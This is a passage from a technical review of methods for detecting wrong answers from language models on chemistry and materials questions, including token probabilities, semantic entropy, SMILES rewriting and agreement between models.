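Token probabilities measure how likely a wording is under the model. They indicate truth only to the extent that the model assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones. Fine-tuning on 125,800 crystals encourages this, but training on general text often does not. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that models may assign a high likelihood to fluent but incorrect text. It therefore uses the average log-probability as one of several inputs to a statistical model, rather than as the probability that the answer is right.

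Token probabilities can also be low when a model is certain, because it can express one claim in many ways. A formation energy of −3.25 eV per atom can also be written as −3.250 eV per atom, or about −314 kilojoules per mole of atoms. A model could be certain that a molecule is aspirin and still split its probability evenly between two SMILES strings that start at opposite ends of the molecule, giving the first token a probability of about 50%. A detector would have to add up the probabilities of all the equivalent answers, but *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that commercial services report probabilities only along the sequence the model wrote, with at most the top 20 alternatives at each position. Twenty alternatives are enough to cover a single digit, but may miss much of the probability when one token can be any of a thousand three-digit groups.

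*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes models that write every number in a single format, with separate tokens for the sign, the exponent and each of a fixed number of digits, so that 72.5 becomes +725 × 10⁻¹. The program blocks any token that would break the format. The format also settles the order of magnitude at the start. In ordinary notation, a 3 could begin 3.25, 32.5 or 325, and *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) notes that the order of magnitude often becomes clear only late, with the decimal point or the end of the number. A model must be trained to use such a format, so it doesn't help with an existing chatbot.

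Even with a fixed format, token probabilities don't account for how far a wrong number is from the correct one. If the correct digit is 3, standard training penalises a model equally for putting the remaining probability on 4 or on 9. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) identifies this mismatch between tokens and continuous values as a cause of poor numerical predictions, and instead trains models with a reward for the complete number. For a detector, the mismatch means that two predictions with the same NLL can have very different likely errors. The spread of repeated numerical answers does reflect distance, but measuring it requires running the model many times.

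### Which models still return token probabilities

Anyone can read the token probabilities of an open model, but the strongest commercial models no longer provide them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not allow. Some smaller or older models, such as GPT-6 Luna, still accept that setting, but users have to turn off reasoning to see the probabilities.

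Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud service and suggested using them to judge how confident a classification is. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply confirmed that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists requests for log-probabilities as ignored and the response field for them as always empty.

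Access to token probabilities might not solve the problem for reasoning models. These models usually reach a conclusion in their reasoning, then mostly repeat it in the final answer. The probabilities in that answer would probably be close to 1 whether or not the conclusion was right, as with the third mention of potassium ferricyanide.

One alternative is to train a separate model to predict whether answers are correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on responses from seven language models. It needs no access to those models' internal workings, and it predicted which of their new responses were correct with an AUROC of 0.862. It also worked to some extent on thirteen models that were not used in training. A chemist would still have to test it on chemistry questions.

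Another approach is to ask the model for an error bar. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, tested this on seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They showed each model between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with measured values of a property, then asked for a prediction and a standard deviation for each of 150 others. With only 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted more accurately than every conventional statistical method they tried. The error bars from all the models were less reliable. On three datasets that the models had not memorised, the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the actual error was mostly 0.2 to 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. The conventional methods' uncertainty estimates were about as good.

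The correlation was higher, about 0.4 to 0.6, on a fourth dataset, which contained solubilities that most of the models had partly memorised. The models stated smaller uncertainties for the molecules whose values they could recall. One conventional method that could not have memorised anything also did better on this dataset, so memorisation may not fully explain the higher correlation. Still, a laboratory that tested a model's error bars on well-known published data could easily overestimate how useful those error bars would be for new compounds.

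## Repeating and rephrasing questions about molecules

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times with randomness switched on and checking whether the answers agree. If the model has learned a fact, it should state it every time, but if it is guessing, its answers will often differ. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

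Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a detector for long answers. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages, mostly about people, and then write each passage 20 more times. For every sentence in the first version, they asked a language model whether each of the other versions supported it. The sentence's score was essentially the share of those versions that did not support it. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong, so random flagging would have an average precision of about 73%. The detector reached 93%, compared with 88% for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Four extra versions worked almost as well as 20.

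### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, measure how much short answers vary in meaning. They draw ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together when the question asks for the capital of France. They then compute the entropy of the groups,

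*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers. The main version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version just counts answers, and it worked about as well.

Suppose a model gives the formula of sotorasib eight times, with the following made-up results:

| Formula | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
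|---|---|---|---|
| C₃₀H₃₀F₂N₆O₃ (correct) | 4 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| C₃₀H₂₈F₂N₆O₃ | 2 | 0.250 | 0.347 |
| C₂₉H₂₈F₂N₆O₃ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| C₃₀H₃₁F₂N₅O₃ | 1 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **1.21** |

The entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 1.21 nats. It would be 0 if all eight answers agreed and ln 8 = 2.08 if they all differed. Dividing by ln 8 gives a normalised score of 0.58.

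Polat and colleagues drew eight answers per question from their 2026 models and flagged a claim when its normalised entropy was above 0.44. At that threshold, a detector that divides the entropy by ln 8 would flag the example, even though the most common formula is correct. It would not flag a model that gave two different formulas four times each, which scores only 0.33, even though at least one of them must be wrong. The score depends on the number of different answers as well as on how often the most common one appears.

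Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. In one of their examples, disagreement between a model's answers reveals an error. When asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, the model sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant of the same protein.

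### Deciding which chemical answers agree

Grouping answers can go wrong even with everyday facts. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some answers were "1 October 1998" while others were just "1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly rated the model as uncertain.

SMILES strings make repeated answers much harder to compare because a program can write the same molecule in many ways. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) explains that the program can start at different atoms and follow the bonds in different orders. It can also write aspirin's ring with alternating double bonds, as `C1=CC=CC=C1`, instead of `c1ccccc1`. If a model wrote aspirin in eight different ways, comparing the raw text would give the maximum entropy for eight answers, even though all of them were correct.

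Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. A language model would be a poor judge of whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule. Hu and colleagues found that models translated common names into SMILES correctly only 29–57% of the time, and into systematic names 45–79% of the time. Chemistry software is more reliable. It reads each string as a set of atoms and bonds, orders the atoms by fixed rules, and writes one standard string, called the canonical SMILES. *From Answers to States* (2026) uses canonical SMILES to mark a test in which models decide whether two strings represent the same molecule.

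Both strings have to be canonicalized with the same software, because two widely used programs, RDKit and OpenBabel, produce different canonical forms. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026) treats switching between them as one way to rewrite a molecule's string without changing the molecule.

A model may specify the three-dimensional arrangement of quinine's atoms in some answers and omit it from others. The canonical SMILES strings then differ, even though the answers may all refer to the same compound. Comparing only which atoms are connected would avoid this mismatch, but it would also match quinine with quinidine, a heart drug with the same connections. The right comparison depends on the question.

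Grouping repeated numerical answers requires a tolerance. When Polat and colleagues check a formation energy against a database, they accept a difference of up to 0.15 eV per atom or 25%. The same rule could group repeated answers, but the result might depend on their order. Suppose a model answers −0.30, −0.42 and −0.54 eV per atom. The middle value is close enough to both of the others, but they are too far from each other. The grouping procedure of Farquhar and colleagues compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If −0.42 comes first, all three values form one group and the entropy is 0, but if −0.30 comes first, −0.54 gets its own group and the entropy is 0.64. Sorting the values before grouping them would at least make the result repeatable.

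Grouping can help despite such problems. In tests on formation energies by Polat and colleagues, it had a precision of 0.51, compared with 0.36 for a simpler agreement score.

Another option is to skip the grouping and use the spread of the numbers. Busch and colleagues asked for each molecular property three times and compared the spread with the error bar that the model stated. On the three datasets that the models had not memorised, the spread ranked the errors better than the stated error bar in only 8 of 126 combinations of model, dataset and number of example molecules. On the partly memorised solubility data, it did so in 24 of 42, because the models repeated the values they could recall. Three answers give only a rough estimate of spread, so more samples might do better.

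### Rewriting the molecule

Repeated sampling keeps the question fixed, but Chen, Hong and Madireddy (2024) also varied the question in *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. A SMILES string can be rewritten without changing the molecule it represents, whereas paraphrasing an ordinary sentence can shift its meaning. An earlier benchmark, *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023), had noted that models may fail to recognise a molecule when its SMILES string changes.

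Chen and colleagues used RDKit to produce several equivalent strings for each molecule. They asked GPT-4 to rank the strings by how confident it was in interpreting them, then replaced the original string in the question with the top-ranked one. The prompt also contained instructions and a few solved examples. They collected several answers to each version of the question and computed the entropy of each set.

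They use "input uncertainty" for the effect of rewriting and "output uncertainty" for the entropy of repeated answers. They report the two separately, not as one score.

#### Yes-or-no questions about properties

In the first test, GPT-4 answered each question five times, for 100 molecules from each of five standard datasets. The questions were whether a molecule blocks BACE-1 (an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease), crosses the blood–brain barrier, is toxic according to clinical trials (ClinTox) or laboratory tests (Tox21), or inhibits HIV.

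| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Entropy, original | Entropy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE-1 | 75.0% | 66.0% | 0.150 | 0.398 |
| Blood–brain barrier | 69.0% | 70.0% | 0.290 | 0.415 |
| ClinTox | 82.0% | 83.3% | 0.319 | 0.427 |
| HIV | 91.0% | 76.3% | 0.060 | 0.292 |
| Tox21 | 70.7% | 53.3% | 0.105 | 0.290 |

Accuracy fell by 15 points on HIV and 17 on Tox21, though Chen and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The average entropy rose on all five datasets, so GPT-4 became less consistent even where its accuracy held up.

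Entropy was a weak detector on these questions. With the original strings, its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.77. One reason is that five yes-or-no answers allow only three scores: 0 if they all agree, 0.50 if they split four to one, and 0.67 if they split three to two. The average entropy of 0.105 on Tox21 means that at most 21% of the molecules had any disagreement. GPT-4 was wrong about 29% of the molecules, so it must have given the same wrong answer five times for at least 8% of them.

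Agreement can also come from a default answer. The published scores imply that only 4 to 13 of the 100 HIV molecules were active. A program that always answered "no" would have had 87–96% accuracy and an entropy of zero.

#### Predicting the product of a reaction

In the second test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write the SMILES string of a reaction's product. Chen and colleagues took 100 reactions from a collection based on US patents and drew up to 20 answers for each. They grouped the answers by structural similarity using the Tanimoto score, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 42 and they share 38, the score is 38 / (40 + 42 − 38) = 0.86. They treated invalid strings as unlike any other answer.

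This grouping is looser than grouping by canonical SMILES, because two different products can be similar enough to fall into one group. The model's answers would then appear consistent even if they named different products. Accuracy, however, required an exact match.

| Model and input | Accuracy | AUROC, 3 answers | AUROC, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 25.0% | 0.864 | 0.927 |
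| GPT-4, rewritten | 7.0% | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 18.6% | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten | 3.6% | 0.919 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are much higher than those for the property questions, probably because there are many possible wrong products. A model that guesses at random between yes and no gives five identical answers one time in 16, but random guesses at a product would almost never match.

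The highest values are based on very few correct answers. GPT-3.5 got only about four of the rewritten reactions right, and the AUROC of 1.000 means that each had lower entropy than every wrong answer. If one of the four had ranked in the middle of the wrong answers, the AUROC would have been about 0.875. GPT-4's result with the original strings is more reliable because it is based on 25 correct answers.

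All of these AUROCs are for entropy computed within one version of the question. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting mainly by comparing accuracies, which requires known answers. They did not test a detector that flags a molecule when its answer changes after rewriting, although a chemist would most likely use the method that way.

### Whether later models still depend on the notation

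Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have shown the same weakness. Runcie and colleagues gave reasoning models from 2025 both canonical strings and strings written in a random order. The models generally did worse with the random order on tasks such as naming molecules and predicting reactions. In one task, the models had to find the shortest path between two marked atoms. The canonical strings always began at one of these atoms, so a model could often find the answer from the other atom's position in the text. Runcie and colleagues suggest that the models relied partly on such shortcuts rather than working out the full structure.

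*MolecularIQ* (2026) found that accuracy also fell when aromatic rings were rewritten with alternating double bonds or when the digits that mark where rings close were changed. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to such changes.

This weakness can cause false alarms when rewriting is used as a detector. If the model misinterprets an unusual string, its answer may change even though the original answer was right. Replacing a drug's name with its SMILES string could be worse, since a model may give the drug's medical use correctly from its name but not from its structure, as ChemDFM often did. A fairer test would use several strings of a kind the model normally handles well and measure the false-alarm rate on molecules with known answers.

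### Consistent answers and correct answers

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied the effect of wording on a larger scale, though not in chemistry. They tested 16 older open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using 10 to 50 versions of each question. They created the versions by shuffling the answer options, changing or reordering the solved examples, or paraphrasing the text.

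They call it "prompt multiplicity" when different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions give different answers. The table shows results for two of the models on Med-HALT (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

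| Model | Questions | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, and shuffling the options barely changed their overall scores. But Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as Llama 3. Checking whether a model's answers agree could therefore catch more of Llama 2's errors, because Llama 3 repeated more of its wrong answers after the options were shuffled.

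For each question, Ganesh and colleagues compute self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer. They count a question as consistent if this probability is at least 0.8. With 20 versions, a split of 18 to 2 gives about 0.81 and passes, while 17 to 3 gives about 0.73 and fails. They then sort questions into consistently right, consistently wrong and inconsistent. A right answer that changes too often with the wording counts as inconsistent, because a user who phrased the question differently might have got a wrong one.

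In one example, the question described a pregnant patient who may have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy. A method that checks consistency would flag only the base version.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common detection scores differ between right and wrong answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. They compared each score's averages across the 16 models on three sets of questions, which gave 12 tests for each comparison. The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05) in 11 of the 12 tests, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6. They conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness.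 Because the tests used averages, they do not show how well a score ranks individual answers. The four scores did not include semantic entropy, and the one based on SelfCheckGPT asked the model whether its answer was correct instead of comparing samples.

### What rephrasing adds to resampling

Resampling shows how much a model's answers vary for one wording. If that wording biases the model towards an answer, every sample will tend to share that bias. Ganesh and colleagues always took the option that the model rated most likely, so repeating an identical prompt would have produced no disagreement. The 60.5% ambiguity of Llama 2 on Med-HALT came entirely from reordering the options.

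A detector could combine the two sources of variation by pooling the answers to both versions of a question. The entropy of the pooled answers equals the average of the two versions' entropies plus an extra amount due to the change of wording. The table shows three made-up molecules, with eight yes-or-no answers to each version.

| Original string | Rewritten string | Average within versions | Due to rewriting | Pooled entropy |
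|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 yes | 8 yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 yes, 4 no | 4 yes, 4 no | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 8 yes | 8 no | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Resampling alone would catch the second case but miss the third, in which the model seems certain both times and must be wrong once. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions. HalluMat, a checker for text about materials, includes a score for consistency across paraphrases.

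Such cases may be common, since most of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues studied were semantic illusions, errors that some rewording of the question corrected. Rephrasing can reveal these errors, but it does not show which answer is right. It also cannot reveal an error that remains under every rewording, as the tetracycline answer did.

Rewording a question can change the answer even when a system looks up facts. Ganesh and colleagues added a search of Wikipedia to two of their question sets and paraphrased the questions. The search made the models consistently right more often, but it also turned many consistent errors into inconsistent ones. It most often returned different documents for different paraphrases when the answers were inconsistent. When a system uses search, a changed answer may reflect different retrieved text as well as uncertainty in the model.

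## Wrong answers that a model gives every time

Agreement methods rely on a model's answers varying when it is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that do not vary. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it in every repeated sample, and an inconsistent error if the samples differ in meaning.

The test for self-consistent errors started with a model's main answer, the one it gives with randomness switched off. If that answer was wrong, the model answered the same question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, and values below 1 make the more likely tokens even more likely. An error counted as self-consistent only if all 15 new answers meant the same as the main answer.

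The questions came from the science set SciQ and from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. One asks for the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The right answer is magnesium, but a model answered aluminium every time. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles, so the model may have learned it from its training text. In another example, a model confused the full moon with the new moon. Tan and colleagues could not establish how common either cause is because they had no access to the training data.

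The definition also includes some errors that more sampling would show to be inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* in each sample, all 15 samples match with probability *q*¹⁵, which is 86% when *q* is 0.99 and still 21% when *q* is 0.90. With only five samples, an error with *q* of 0.90 would look self-consistent 59% of the time. In the study, the number of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten.

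### How the mix of errors changes with model size

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA for nine models from two families. The last column gives self-consistent errors as a share of all errors.

| Model | Self-consistent | Inconsistent | Share self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
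| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

They conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or even increase as models get larger, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. SciQ showed the same pattern. The TriviaQA counts are a little more encouraging than that conclusion. Self-consistent errors peak at 7 or 8 billion parameters and then fall by about a fifth to a quarter in the largest models, while inconsistent errors fall by more than half over the same range.

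The last column matters most for detection because an agreement method can flag only errors that vary between samples. Its recall on TriviaQA therefore could not exceed 95% for the smallest Llama model or 68% for the largest. Better models make fewer errors, but repeated sampling cannot detect a larger share of them. All nine models date from 2024, and nobody has published the same counts for the strongest models of 2026.

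### How the detectors performed

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors in each.

One of the detectors is a small neural network that takes the model's internal states as input. These are the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. The detector uses the numbers from one layer at the last token of the answer to predict whether the answer is wrong. Training it requires questions with known answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

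| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Internal states, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Internal states, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors about as well as guessing or worse, with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across the four models and both question sets. This follows almost directly from the definition. Entropy is at its minimum when every sample agrees, so no right answer can have lower entropy than a self-consistent error, and any right answer that varies even slightly has higher entropy and is rated more suspect.

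The drop for internal states is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues infer that the answering model's internal states may not contain enough information to catch these errors. The states do contain some of that information, since 0.73 is well above chance.

### Reading a second model's internal states

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to have a second model read the question and the first model's answer. A separate classifier reads the second model's internal states, and the two scores combine as

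score = (1 − *λ*) *s*₁ + *λ* *s*₂,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the error scores from the first and second model's states. The team chose *λ* on separate validation questions, but simply setting it to 0.5 also gave clear gains. The second model reads the answer once and writes nothing, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the second model was Qwen2.5 14B. With classifiers trained on TriviaQA and tested on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83. In cross-dataset tests like this one, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 for all four models on both question sets. This is the relevant kind of test for a chemist, who would probably have to train the classifiers on one type of question and use them on another.

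The size of the second model mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.825 with its own states alone. Adding a 3B Qwen raised it to 0.836, and adding a 3B Llama raised it to 0.845. With the largest model from each family, it reached 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. A 70B model stores more facts than a 7B one, so much of the gain may come from its having the answer. The gain from the 3B Llama is better evidence that using a different model helps in itself, but it was only 0.02. Tan and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of asking the larger model the question and using its answer.

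The method depends on the two models making different self-consistent errors. In the May 2025 preprint of the paper, Tan and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B shared 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. The published version instead compares Qwen2.5 7B with five other models, which shared 5–14% of its self-consistent errors on TriviaQA but 13–29% on the science questions in SciQ. These figures count only cases in which the other model also gave the same wrong answer every time. They leave out cases in which it gave that answer in most samples but not all, so a single answer from another model could repeat the error more often than the figures suggest.

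Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found much more overlap in a small check of two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check used 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both models were wrong on 14 of them, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picks each letter. But coincidental matches are more likely with only three wrong options, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

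### Agreement on harder science questions

SciQ and TriviaQA mostly ask for single facts. GPQA questions usually require several steps, and high agreement between samples is an even poorer guide to correctness there. Ding analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. When the prompt asked it to write out its reasoning first, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%.

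The course participants did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. Again, GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but they were no more accurate.

Drawing more samples does not correct these errors. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong majorities arise because a model has a fixed preference for one wrong option on each question. They estimated the preference from some runs, used it to simulate independent answers, and compared the result with other runs. On GPQA, the preference accounted for 81–93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong majorities and nearly all of it in five open models. The samples behave much like independent draws from a biased distribution, so drawing more only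 shows the bias more clearly.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 70% of the time, a vote over 64 samples will almost always choose the wrong one, so the chance of a right answer falls from 30% to nearly zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 66.7% of GPQA's 93 chemistry questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 68.8% for Llama 3 8B, higher shares than in biology or physics. Across all 198 GPQA questions, Qwen's accuracy still rose from 34% to 37%, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions.

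Bahuguna also checked the token probabilities of Qwen's final answers. Even when a sample's answer differed from the majority answer, its letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. The model's written reasoning had already reached that letter.

Current models usually reason before answering, which has two opposite effects. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. For each question, he measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. For example, if six of eight answers are wrong, with four giving one value and two giving another, that probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

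On GPQA, reasoning raised this probability from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32B model. It would be about 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options. The probability also rose on the four other question sets, including three in mathematics. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that each model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, and the probability again rose in all nine cases that had enough data.

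But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement remained a useful detector, although with reasoning its AUROC on the four question sets other than MATH-500 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

### Scattered words and steady numbers in materials science

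In materials science, the type of answer seems to affect whether errors repeat. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave 25 models four tasks and asked every question ten times.

Two tasks required answers in words. In one, models completed facts from MatKG, a collection of links between materials, properties and uses extracted from papers. They did this by answering questions such as what the key properties of barium titanate are. In the other, they assigned a compound to one of the seven crystal systems. The remaining tasks required numerical values for the band gap and the dielectric constant, which describes how strongly a material responds to an electric field. The prompts described each compound only by its composition.

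The team tested the models before and after fine-tuning them on each task. Errors for the numerical tasks are root-mean-square errors, and the dielectric constant has no unit.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Best after fine-tuning | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatKG facts | 2–6% right | 68% (GPT-4.1 mini) | −68% for GPT-4.1 mini, −99% for Zephyr 7B |
| Crystal system | 13–39% right | 66% (GPT-4.1 mini) | Fell as accuracy rose |
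| Band gap | 1.3 eV (GPT-4.1), 2.2 eV (Llama 2 13B) | 0.70 eV (Llama 3 70B) | +99% for GPT-4o, −92% for Zephyr 7B |
| Dielectric constant | 5.4 to 29 | 1.8 (GPT-4o) | +480% for Llama 3 70B, −50% for Llama 3 8B |

Before fine-tuning, the models' wrong text answers varied widely between runs. Their wrong numerical answers were consistent, which Venugopal and colleagues call "confident hallucination". Fine-tuning made the text answers more accurate and more consistent. It also made the numerical answers more accurate, but their entropy rose in some models and fell in others.

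Venugopal and colleagues conclude that high entropy is a reliable warning for answers in words but a weak one for numbers. However, they compared averages for whole models and did not measure how well entropy separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones. The results after fine-tuning suggest that entropy could also miss many errors in worded answers. Fine-tuned Zephyr 7B was right on 57% of the MatKG questions, and its entropy had fallen by 99%. Even if its entropy had started at the maximum for ten runs, the remaining 1% is so low that the runs could have disagreed on only about 7% of the questions. The model must therefore have given the same wrong answer all ten times on roughly a third of the questions, whereas its errors had varied more between runs before fine-tuning.

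### Why the numbers might be steadier

Part of the steadiness probably comes from the sampling temperature, which was 0.1. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives one value a probability of 60% and another 40%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to 98%, and all ten runs will match 84% of the time. At the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, the first value would have a probability of only 69%. Steady numbers are therefore weak evidence of confidence, because a model can repeat a number ten times even if it gives that number only a slightly higher probability than another. The temperature was the same for words and numbers, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

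The entropies may not be comparable. The paper's results section bases the entropy of numbers on their variance, while its methods section gives one formula for all tasks, based on how often each distinct output appears. Unlike variance, that formula ignores how far apart the numbers are. It could also count 1.5 and 1.50 as different answers, and Venugopal and colleagues suggest that entropy on the numerical tasks partly reflects formatting. On the MatKG questions, a model's answers may vary without being wrong. Barium titanate, for example, has several key properties, and a model may name a different one in each run.

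Some of the band gaps that the model gave consistently may have been correct. The reference values came from calculations, and correct measured values can be one to two electronvolts higher, as in the study by Polat and colleagues. GPT-4.1's error of 1.3 eV is about what one would expect if the model repeated measured values. If so, fine-tuning on computed values would lower the error partly by teaching the model which kind of value to give. The prompts also gave only the composition, so they did not specify which crystal form the question was about.

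Wrong numbers can also vary. Polat and colleagues found that the 2026 models they tested gave scattered formation energies. Venugopal and colleagues tested older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and many of them are small. The newest commercial models they tested are from the GPT-4.1 family.

Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the numbers may also be poor because a model holds useful information about a property but loses some of it when writing the value as text. To test this, they trained simple statistical models to predict the property from the internal states at each layer of three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For band gaps, predictions from intermediate layers were at least as good as the text output. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?* gives some independent support for the idea that such layers hold chemical knowledge. It reports a spiral in the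 internal states of Llama models that matches the arrangement of the periodic table.

The dielectric constant gave the opposite result. Predictions from the internal states had an error of 6 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the text. Most of the difference came from compounds with unusually high values. For compounds close to the average, the error from the internal states was 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the text, depending on the model. The dielectric dataset was also much smaller, but when the team reduced the band-gap data to the same size, predictions of band gaps from the internal states were still about as accurate as those from the text.

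These tests could explain why a number that a model writes is inaccurate, but not why the model repeats it. They also used fine-tuned models, whereas the repeated errors were most striking before fine-tuning. For band gaps, a laboratory with an open model could get a second estimate from the model's internal states and check any compound for which it differs from the written answer. Nobody has yet measured how many of the repeated errors this would catch.

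## Agreement between different models

When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, comparing its samples won't reveal the mistake, but another model might answer differently. An ensemble combines several models, for example by taking a majority vote or by accepting an answer only when enough of them agree. It can detect errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

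### Accepting only unanimous answers

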